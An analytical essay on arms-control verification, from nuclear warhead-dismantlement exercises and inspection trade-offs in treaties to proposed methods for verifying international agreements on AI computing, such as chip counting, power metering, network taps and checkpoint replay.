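In 2009 the test was for cobalt-60. The two countries later adapted the device to recognise plutonium suitable for weapons, which contains a high proportion of plutonium-239 compared with plutonium-240. The exact proportion in a warhead may be secret, so the device checks only whether it is above a threshold:

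*green light if plutonium-239 ÷ plutonium-240 is greater than the agreed threshold*

Suppose the threshold is 10. Material with 94% plutonium-239 and 6% plutonium-240 has a ratio of almost 16 and gets a green light. Plutonium from a power reactor, with perhaps 60% and 24%, has a ratio of 2.5 and gets a red one. The inspectors see the same green light whether the ratio is 11 or 16. But they must not be allowed to change the threshold and measure again, because after several attempts they could work out the secret ratio.

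A green light in this test also does not prove that the object is a weapon. The ratio is the same for a small lump of plutonium as for the core of a bomb, so a host could pass with a fraction of the material. Norway and Britain considered adding a minimum mass, but the inspectors could use one only if the host was willing to declare something about the mass. Even then, a green light would show only that the object was consistent with a weapon.

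### Who can trust the equipment

Either side could tamper with an information barrier. If the inspectors supply it, it might secretly store the full measurements for them. If the host supplies it, hidden code might make it show a green light regardless of what is in the container. The inspectors would like to take the device apart afterwards, but the host may refuse because the part that processed the data could still hold secrets.

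Norway and Britain therefore agreed on every part of the design and used ordinary commercial components that were easy to examine. The inspectors could ask the host to replace a component before a measurement and then check the one it had removed. This makes tampering riskier for the host. Suppose the host supplies ten components that should be identical but has altered one. If the inspectors choose at random which to install, they have a one in ten chance of picking the altered one. If the host alters all ten, the inspectors can discover this by examining any of the nine spares, provided they can recognise the alteration.

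It may be difficult to recognise, especially in software. The team wrote the program in two computer languages, one close to the machine's own code, to see which version was easier to check. In 2012 it tested the device on samples of several hundred grams of plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. Further tests in 2014 used standard samples of known composition. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom still described the device as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, says the difficulty of trusting equipment has limited what treaties can measure, and gives New START's fairly crude radiation detectors as an example.

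### Norwegian inspectors at a British weapons site

In December 2010 the two countries swapped roles to match their real nuclear status. Norwegians, now playing Luvania, inspected a building at the Atomic Weapons Establishment that had no part in dismantling British warheads. To prepare for a later inspection, they had to understand the building, the containers and the route a warhead would take. The British hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help.

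This exercise went less well for the inspectors. The hosts gave them no plans of the building and described it so vaguely that the two sides misunderstood each other about its purpose. The hosts would not explain how the containers were made, so the Norwegians could not judge whether a seal or a radiation detector would work on them. Fire and explosives rules reduced the inspectors' time and made it harder for them to talk to each other. The team could not identify the routes by which someone might remove material, and left with an incomplete understanding of the building and the work done there.

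Plant reports that Norwegian participants saw the visit as a turning point because they realised that their British partners' security concerns were genuine. A sceptic could say that Britain had persuaded the outsiders to accept restrictions they could not check. Norway and the United Kingdom concede in their 2010 account that a host cannot always explain why something is sensitive, because the explanation might itself reveal the secret. An outside inspector may therefore find it hard to tell a necessary restriction from an excuse.

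Britain shared far more with the United States over the same years. The two allies can exchange nuclear secrets under a 1958 agreement, and they held exercises at each other's real weapon assembly plants and measured secret objects together. In 2011 they rehearsed a dismantling at Burghfield, a British warhead plant, using a realistic mock-up that contained real fissile material. Plant judges that Britain did vastly more work with the Americans, with much less publicity, and that the Norwegian project's early value lay mainly in the fact that it happened. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that, even with this access, the British-American exercise showed how easily confidence in the process could be disrupted.

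### Four countries at RAF Honington

In 2015 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. After two years of preparation they held a two-week exercise, LETTERPRESS, in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former British nuclear weapons base. Plant describes it as the first research project of this kind to include several states with nuclear weapons and several without. The exercise used the casings of retired British WE177 bombs and the base's old storage buildings.

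The Norwegian project had concentrated on dismantling, but governments might want to check warheads well before they agree to dismantle them. LETTERPRESS covered the period between removing warheads from service and delivering them for dismantling. According to the Quad's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), the players followed warheads through storage and transport and compared them with others staying in service. They also tested whether the base's declaration was complete, which matters because accurate records of ten declared warheads would be of little use if an undeclared eleventh were in another building.

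*Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) reports that a joint inspection body succeeded within the exercise and that states with and without nuclear weapons both contributed to the checks. Outsiders cannot easily test this claim, since Plant found only general briefings and no detailed public report like those on the Norwegian project. He also suspected tensions among the partners and doubted that Britain's small budget would let it repeat the exercise to train specialists from other countries.

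The partnership later held an exercise at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, with about 40 participants from the same four countries. Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority (DSA, 2024) says this exercise added continuous monitoring, to make sure that a plant was not secretly producing or maintaining weapons between inspections.

### The unsealed container at Jülich

France and Germany organised two exercises at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, for a partnership on disarmament verification that the United States had started. The first, in September 2019, had participants from 11 countries, according to Kegler, Kirchner and colleagues. The second, in April 2022, also had experts from 11 countries. *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, by Duckworth, Akiyama and colleagues, describes with unusual frankness how the second exercise failed.

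The imaginary host, "Ipindovia", had agreed to reduce its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500. A team of inspectors from states with and without nuclear weapons had to check that none of the fissile material went missing when the host dismantled one warhead. A radioactive source stood in for about 50 grams of plutonium. The inspectors had cameras, seals, radiation detectors at the exit and a device that compared an object's radiation pattern with an earlier recording. The device could show that an object was still the same one without revealing its secret pattern.

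On the fourth day the hosts suggested moving the container of fissile material to another room before sealing it. The inspectors present agreed without asking their team leader. Nobody had searched that room for radioactive material or hidden exits, and only one inspector, accompanied by several hosts, watched the move. One of the two cameras covering the room then froze for a few minutes. The terminal for the electronic seal also failed, and the hosts brought in a replacement that nobody had declared authenticated.

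Afterwards the inspectors said they could not rule out that a host leaning over the container had removed something, or that material was stuck to the trolley. They would not rely fully on the account of their own colleagues, whom the hosts might have distracted, coerced or bribed. The hosts were confident that nothing had gone missing, but the inspectors refused to confirm that the dismantling had taken place without diversion.

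COVID-19 restrictions had prevented the teams from preparing together, and some participants were new to verification, so the result exaggerates how often a trained team would fail. But it also shows why chain of custody is so demanding. The inspectors at Jülich could not recreate the missing minutes, whereas missile inspectors who doubt a count can often count again.

### When inspection teaches the secret

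The NPT restricts both sides when a state without nuclear weapons inspects a state that has them. Article I forbids the states with nuclear weapons to help others make them, and Article II forbids the others to seek or receive such help. If a British official showed a Norwegian inspector a warhead's design, both governments could be in breach, even if they had acted only to prove that Britain was disarming.

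Some secrets are much harder to share than others because the host cannot undo the disclosure. After telling inspectors how it guards a building, a host could change the guards' routine, but it cannot make another government forget how a warhead works. Copied AI model weights would be similarly hard to take back. Details that are harmless alone, such as a container's weight, its dimensions and the radiation outside it, can also be dangerous in combination. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host agree to requests only in principle until it has seen all of them.

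Inspectors may need some of the forbidden knowledge to do their job. In the 1960s the United States ran Field Test 34 to find out whether observers could tell that fissile material had come from a real weapon. Plant reports the conclusion that observers would almost certainly have to learn something about the weapon's design to be confident. Information barriers reduce what they have to learn, but the initialization problem remains.

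Norway and Britain concluded that non-nuclear-weapon states could help maintain the chain of custody, but that it was unclear what part they could play in identifying the warhead at the start. Inspectors from another nuclear-weapon state might identify it and then hand over to a mixed team. Article I would be less of an obstacle, though the host would still want to keep the warhead's design from a rival. The excluded states would also have to take the rival's word that the object was a real warhead, although they had joined the inspection partly to avoid relying on the nuclear powers.

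## What an inspection can reveal to an adversary

An inspector who enters a base to count missiles may also notice how the guards work, where the fuel is and how many of the other weapons are usable. For that reason, a host that has kept every promise may still refuse the visit. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider this problem the main obstacle to limiting weapons. An agreement needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so much that the other side would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement.

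### When no level of access is enough

Arming is expensive, and two rivals would both be better off if they could agree on the same balance of power at a lower cost. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they rarely do, because a state could in principle admit enough inspectors to make cheating visible. To explain it, Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The agreement holds only if the first state is likely enough to be caught cheating and the second would not gain more by attacking or arming with the help of what its inspectors have learned. When satellites and spies are good enough to catch cheating, the states do not need inspectors, and the second condition is not an obstacle.

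A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions can clash. Suppose two states consider banning a type of missile. The host would gain 30 points by cheating undetected and lose 20 if it were caught. Cheating stops paying once the chance of detection reaches:

*gain from cheating ÷ (gain from cheating + loss if caught) = 30 ÷ (30 + 20) = 60%*

The rival values the agreement at 15 points, so it will break it if the secrets its inspectors collect are worth more than that.

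| Access | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of the secrets to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 0 |
| Announced visits to declared bases | 45% | 10 |
| Short-notice visits to bases and factories | 65% | 25 |
| Any place at any time | 95% | 60 |

Satellites and announced visits detect too little cheating, while the other two kinds of access reveal too much. The two states therefore reach no agreement, although both would like the missiles gone.

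They might succeed by raising the limit. If each side could keep a hundred missiles, a few hidden ones would matter less. If the gain from cheating were only 10 points, the required chance of detection would fall to 33%, and announced visits would be enough. Or they might find a better instrument, such as a sensor at the factory gate that catches 65% of cheats and reveals secrets worth only 10 points.

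Coe and Vaynman's model implies that an agreement would be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors could learn only whether the host was complying. The rival would see a breach at once and could respond as quickly as if it had never signed. They show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

The great powers' negotiations between the world wars fit the model well. They limited battleships, which took years to build in yards that spies could watch, but they failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, so governments would have needed inspectors to tell civilian production from military. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have seen how few arms it had. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable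 only while other countries did not know. The British worried about their friends as well as their enemies, since France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

During the INF negotiations, both governments changed their minds about how risky inspection was. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to examine American stealth technology and radar. It dropped the proposal and designed the narrower checks at the Votkinsk gate. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, came to see inspection as less risky, partly because they had concluded that their generals were resisting it mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

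Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much spending the trade-off caused. Although they show that officials worried about the trade-off in many negotiations, some of those talks might have failed without it.

### When civilian and military work look alike

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used as weapons and describes each by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much access inspectors need. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology, and it affects how many other secrets inspectors are likely to see.

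| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: good prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted visits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and spacecraft: almost no agreements |

Inspectors have to enter an enrichment plant to check that it is not making bomb material, but they learn little there about the host's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, yet they did not mention any military risk beyond the nuclear programme.

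Spacecraft were a harder problem. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons against satellites. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for a ban to include the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have shown what each spacecraft could do. But the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that what inspectors learned could create an unacceptable risk, because satellites by then served much of the armed forces and the economy.

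This pattern is suggestive, but only five of the technologies fall into the worst group, and the researchers assigned the groups using their own judgment. Their account also differs from Coe and Vaynman's on an important case. An American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, while talks on similar limits succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success. Vaynman and Volpe point out that civilian and military rockets had also come to look different, as space rockets grew larger and missiles moved into silos. Both changes happened in the same few years, so it is impossible to tell from this case which mattered more.

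Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the worst group, because military and civilian software may look the same and both will be in use almost everywhere. The computers are a less difficult case. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers an agreement on large AI training runs and places the computing clusters between missiles and biotechnology. The clusters are large and use a lot of power, but one cluster may serve businesses, intelligence agencies and the military.

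### Three inspections or seven

A well-known dispute over how much inspection to allow concerned nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits a year, when the United States was suggesting 20, according to a chronology in TIME. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that any more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In November 1961 his government withdrew the offer and accused the West of wanting to send in "NATO spies".

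Khrushchev offered two or three visits again in December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet official that two to four would be enough. Dean, who had spoken with the official informally and without an interpreter, insisted that he had said eight to ten. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, but the Soviet Union would not go above three.

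In Kennedy (1963), *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, President Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage on the way to a site and suggested special arrangements for tremors near sensitive defence installations. He also admitted that he was not sure he fully understood why inspections gave Khrushchev such difficulty.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* and its attached papers describe the American plan for these visits. Inspectors would fly low over 700 to 800 square kilometres, search the area on foot and drill if necessary, with Soviet observers present. They could visit only the sites of tremors that an international official had certified as unexplained. Each team in the Soviet Union would have an American or British leader, with half its members from those two countries and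 half from countries allied with neither side. For visits to the United States, Soviet citizens would replace the Americans and British. The Americans were also willing to let the international official choose the whole team, as long as it included nobody from the host country. The plan gave outsiders a part in inspecting both superpowers, but the Soviet delegates argued about the number of visits and did not respond on who should carry them out.

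Even seven visits would have covered at most 5,600 square kilometres, or about 0.03% of Soviet territory. Inspectors could not have chosen to visit a military base. It is therefore hard to see why three visits a year would be safe but seven intolerable, unless Moscow mainly feared the inspectors' journeys or the precedent the visits would set.

The American number was no easier to justify. The Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko asked how far automatic earthquake stations would reduce the number of visits the United States needed. William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, doubted that the two were exactly related and said that "political judgments" came into it. But he objected to three visits on practical grounds, because a government would have to save one until almost the end of the year in case of a late tremor, leaving only two for the months before.

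In April the American and British ambassadors reportedly offered Khrushchev a compromise of 30 inspection visits over seven years, or just over four a year (*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report in Papers Past). In July he refused to allow any inspections. The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not need inspectors, and left underground testing legal.

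The treaty fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, since it banned only the tests that the parties could monitor from outside. The bargaining fits less well, because by April the two sides differed by little more than one visit a year, and one more visit can hardly have turned a safe number into a dangerous one. They also disagreed about other matters, including who would run the detection system, so agreeing on the number of visits might not have produced a full ban.

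### Who decides what is adequate

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied these and later test-ban talks in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). According to Daley's summary, she argues that scientists can estimate how small an explosion their instruments will detect and how often the instruments will give a false alarm, but cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should accept. Politicians decide that, and opponents of an agreement can use real uncertainty to keep raising the standard.

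One such uncertainty was how easily a state could hide a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which muffles the explosion. The state would have to dig the cavity, contain the radioactive material and hide the work. Opponents of a test ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson argued that advances in detecting earthquakes had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted, but the US government maintained that a state could still conceal tests below five kilotons.

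38 North's *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018) similarly calls verification "a political judgment in a technical guise". SIPRI's *The politics of verification* says that relations between governments, unlike solutions to technical problems, can deteriorate almost overnight.

Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic politics matters but think it follows from the trade-off. They argue that if inspections were harmless, each government could admit enough inspectors to satisfy the other side's hawks. This assumes the hawks want to be satisfied. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department wanted to resume nuclear testing because they thought the pause was delaying new weapons. No number of inspections in the Soviet Union would have removed that objection.

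Gallagher's argument that politicians chose the number seven does not show that three would have been enough. A government can exaggerate a risk for political reasons and still be right to worry about it.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

The fear of spies was well founded in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It borrowed many of its experts from governments. Coe and Vaynman, who rely largely on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. At the time, the United States was secretly helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him.

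Some of the places that inspectors most needed to see were also where Saddam Hussein was most vulnerable. He lived in palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn about his protection. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind.

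Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons, though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq could have let inspectors go anywhere, and the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Iraq had more to conceal than Saddam's movements. It had hidden most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors until his son-in-law defected, and it planned to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. The model also assumes that each side knows what the other stands to lose, yet Coe and Vaynman find that Washington was largely unaware of how much Iraq feared the inspections. Misunderstanding may have contributed as much to the war as a real conflict between transparency and security.

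They also argue that enough inspectors could have proved that Iraq was disarmed, since American-led investigators did so after the invasion. But those investigators worked in a country whose government had fallen. Their success shows that a thorough search was technically possible, but not whether any government could have survived permitting one.

In principle, a neutral inspectorate would avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. UNSCOM shows how this can fail when one of the governments supplying the experts wants to use the visits for another purpose. A host that agreed to outside inspection would have to consider its inspectors' nationalities and which other governments they might be helping.

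### Iran's objections to individual inspectors

The IAEA's safeguards agreements let a state reject individual inspectors, which gives it some protection against spies. But a state can also use this right to remove the inspectors who know its programme best. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced IAEA inspectors, reportedly French and German nationals, after their governments had criticised its nuclear work. Iran did not have to show that any of them had spied. The agency could propose replacements, but they would need time to learn what their predecessors had known about the enrichment plants.

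A stronger reason for Iran to fear inspection is that its enemies might use the results to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Information from the bases would have been more useful to an attacker.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attacks. There is no public proof that the attackers relied on inspectors' data, and Israeli and American intelligence services had studied the main sites for years. But after the bombing, Iran could argue that accepting inspectors had not protected it. The curbs on the agency also made it harder for other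 governments to find out what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium.

### Germs and chemicals

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would endanger military and commercial secrets and do little to catch cheats.

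The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, as Daley says. To tell which it is making, an inspector might have to examine samples and processes that a company spent years developing. Research on defending against germs is also hard to distinguish from research on using them as weapons, and it may reveal where a country is vulnerable. But Daley says members also quarrelled over export controls, so the protocol's failure does not show that secrecy alone makes biological inspections impossible.

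The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, routinely sends international inspectors into private plants, even though the thousands of plants that make or use chemicals might seem to make inspection just as difficult. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the small, specialised place chemical weapons had in most armed forces. An inspector in a pesticide factory might learn a trade secret but would see little of military value. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect such secrets, and managed access helps to do so.

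The convention also lets a state reject proposed inspectors it distrusts, or object to an inspector later. Once the organisation has announced a team for a particular visit, however, the host cannot have any member removed, so a government cannot weaken a team when it learns where the team is going.

In a challenge inspection, the accusing state has no nationals on the team, but it may send an observer if the host agrees. The observer can be a national of the accusing state or of a third country. Under the convention, the host should normally accept the observer, and the final report must record any refusal.

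The host can also protect itself by delaying. It has up to 36 hours after the inspectors land to bring them to the edge of the site, and up to 108 hours before it must let them in. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. A host could use the delay to shut down a computer or cover a machine, but removing a production line unseen would be harder.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have deterred cheating, or governments may have thought the accusation too risky. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England in 2018, Britain accused Russia of secretly making and storing nerve agents but did not request a challenge inspection. The 1998 US law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

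The routine visits are good evidence that private companies can tolerate foreign inspectors. The convention is much weaker evidence that a great power would let inspectors search a secret military site after a rival accused it, because nobody has tested that promise.

### Whether better tools help

Daley argues that better technology can worsen the trade-off, even though it may also let inspectors see more of what they need and less of everything else. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large AI training runs in advance and a joint body checks records of how the chips were used. AI software could search those records for an undeclared run, but it might also reveal how often a company runs experiments, where its computing is unreliable or how fast the country could mobilise its chips in an emergency. A host must also consider what its rival could infer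 from the stored records years later with better software.

A host that feared such inferences would hand over less data, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country could use that doubt to demand more access, giving the host more reason to fear spying. A more powerful monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

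As a remedy, Daley proposes *filterability*, which means that the host should be able to check what a monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed, so that it need not trust the inspectors to ignore everything else. An information barrier does something similar for a single measurement of a warhead, but doing it for a whole country's computing is much harder. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he concedes that it remains conjecture whether such methods would work against a hostile state.

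He offers no case in which a better instrument wrecked an agreement, and most of the Cold War examples suggest that better instruments helped. Satellites made it easier to limit missiles without inspectors, and the sensor at Votkinsk let Americans check for one missile without learning the details of another. But those tools were used to check narrow facts about large objects, while detailed computing records could reveal many things that nobody had thought to ask about when the agreement was signed.

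Baker is more hopeful. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and let inspectors work close to secret equipment. He argues that fears about AI inspections could be reduced to a level that states managed in nuclear arms control, provided engineers develop secure ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. Daley's remedy depends on much the same unproven technology. Without it, a government would be right to assume that a rival might eventually learn to read any record it gave inspectors.

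## What inspectors would examine in a leading AI state

How much an AI inspection reveals depends largely on what the inspectors are checking. Counting the chips in a data hall requires much less access than finding out what those chips computed last month, and testing a finished model brings inspectors close to its weights. Verifying a limit on AI development would probably require several kinds of checks, because a company could declare all its chips and still use them for a forbidden project.

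In *training*, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to adjust a large model's weights. In *inference*, the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks, often on the same kind of chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four colleagues in 2025, divides the inspectors' job into two parts. They must confirm that the declared work happened and obeyed the rules, and that nobody did large amounts of undeclared work, either on known chips or at hidden sites. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so an accurate count of chips can't make up for poor records of how they were used.

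### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method that needs no new technology. Inspectors visit each declared data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This supports a claim about how much computing power the state has at those sites, but not about how the state uses it. The inspectors also see which chips the state uses and how it has arranged them.

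Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. Older chips would be harder to track, because inspectors would have to rely on owners' declarations and sales records. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research organisation Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. A first inventory could therefore omit many chips, and visits to declared sites would never reveal them.

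Some checks on a chip's location can work from a distance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates site visits as established but invasive, and a newer method based on signal delays as not invasive. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so the method probably needs more secure chips.

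### How many chips to check

Inspectors may also want to know whether someone has altered the chips, for instance to disable a monitoring feature. They could not examine a million chips by hand, but a random sample can be surprisingly effective. Suppose the host has altered 1% of a very large stock and inspectors examine 300 chips:

*chance of finding at least one altered chip = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%*

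The number of chips inspectors need to check depends far more on the share that has been altered than on the size of the stock. Three hundred checks give almost the same chance of finding an altered chip among one million chips as among ten million, but if the host had altered only 0.1%, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- The inventory is complete.
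- Every chip is equally likely to be chosen, and the host can't swap a chip after learning of the choice.
- An examination always reveals an alteration. If it succeeded only half the time, inspectors would need about 600 checks.
- Inspectors choose individual chips from the whole stock.

The last assumption would be inconvenient to meet in practice, because inspectors would rather check many chips in one building than travel to hundreds. Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 100 buildings, and all 10,000 altered chips are in one of them. If inspectors pick three buildings at random and check 100 chips in each, they still check 300 chips, but their chance of finding an altered one falls to 3%.

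The depth of the examination also affects the cost. An inspector can look at a seal in a minute. To search for hidden circuits, technicians would have to strip a chip layer by layer and scan each layer under a microscope, which destroys the chip. Baker and his colleagues use a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100, so destroying 300 of them would cost $9 million, excluding laboratory costs. The host would also reveal the chip's design, which may belong to a company in a third country.

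### Buildings and electricity

Inspectors would compare a data centre's halls with the declared plans, then read the electricity meters. Ten thousand H100 chips draw roughly 10 megawatts with their supporting equipment. If a hall declared to hold that many drew 15 megawatts, the host would have to explain the difference.

Meters are less useful for finding out what the chips are doing. A chip may use from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the task and how well the software is written. Its power use also does not closely match its useful output. Inspectors would therefore look for a combination of signs, such as a declared job that ran unusually slowly and used too much electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) obtains a limit on hidden computing about five times tighter by assuming that the hidden work resembles AI computations the researchers measured,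 but that assumption may not hold for a host trying to cheat.

Months of power records could show a rival when a company was busiest and how fast it was expanding. The inspected state would worry more about visits to a site that also held military equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from such equipment now, so that they can admit inspectors later.

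Harack and his colleagues suggest housing computers that armed forces need to hide in small data centres built into shipping containers. Both sides would check the equipment in a joint facility and seal the container, and the owner would then move it to a secret place. Sensors inside would keep transmitting readings to show whether anyone had tampered with it. The team calls the idea highly speculative. The readings might reveal the container's location, and the owner might have to bring it back whenever a broken chip needed replacing.

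### Network links

Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so inspectors could learn a lot from *network taps*, devices that copy what passes along a cable. Baker and his colleagues propose taps that keep a random sample of the traffic, which inspectors would compare with the declared work. A tap could not keep everything, because a connection between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Taps between individual chips would capture more, but engineers would have to build them into some of the industry's most advanced and closely guarded equipment.

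A tap is also a serious danger to the host, because model weights, training data and customers' questions may all pass through it, and a dishonest inspector could hide a transmitter inside. The two sides would have to agree on a simple design, scan every device and take some apart. If the traffic is encrypted, the host must also provide a way to read it, which could weaken the host's security.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a less revealing design. Taps where the data centre connects to the outside world record a *hash* of all the data that enters or leaves. A hash is a short string calculated from the data. It changes if the data changes, and nobody can practically use it to reconstruct the data. The host keeps the data, and if inspectors later ask to check some of it, they can use the hash to confirm that they have the right version.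 So far this is only a design, with a cost estimate for a demonstration device.

Inspectors could also limit how much data the cables can carry, so that they would not need to read the traffic. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that are closely connected to each other but have only a slow link to everything else. The slow link would let the chips answer users' questions, since a page of text takes only a few kilobytes, but would make it inefficient for them to join a large training run. Groups of chips training a model together would normally exchange updates roughly the size of the model over and over, and a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code. However, engineers are finding ways to train models over slower links, so a limit that works today may not work for long.

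### Records of computing work

A data centre can log every job its chips run. Inspectors would use these logs to check whether the declared jobs account for nearly all the available chip time. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If declared jobs account for 6.9 million and a forbidden training run would need 2 million, the remaining 0.3 million are not enough. But if 0.3 million went unexplained every month, the total would pass 2 million in seven months. Inspectors would therefore have to keep a running total, and the host would have to keep its unexplained time very low for years.

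The host could also exaggerate how much computing a permitted job required and use the difference for something else. One answer is to have the chips produce signed records of their work. Several companies sell or have announced chips with *confidential computing*, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without revealing the data to each other. The feature is mostly meant for customers who rent computers from a company they don't entirely trust. A government that controls the building, and perhaps the chip's manufacturer, is a much more capable opponent. Baker and his colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in related security features from Intel and AMD. Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia did not intend the version on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

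Job records are sensitive even without the model weights. They may identify customers, show that an intelligence agency rented half a building, or reveal that a company has abandoned one line of research for another. For inspectors to check inference, the host would also have to store some of the questions people ask the model. Those people may include doctors, lawyers and foreign officials who never agreed to the inspection.

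### Repeating part of a training run

Inspectors can test a training record by doing some of the work again. Developers regularly save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at different moments in training. The check would work roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer gives the inspectors hashes of its checkpoints, data and code.
2. Afterwards, the inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
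3. A secure computer loads the first checkpoint of each pair and repeats the training that supposedly followed.
4. The computer compares the result with the second checkpoint.

A match supports the claim that the declared code and data produced that part of the model. Inspectors can then judge more reliably how much computation the training run required and whether it used forbidden data.

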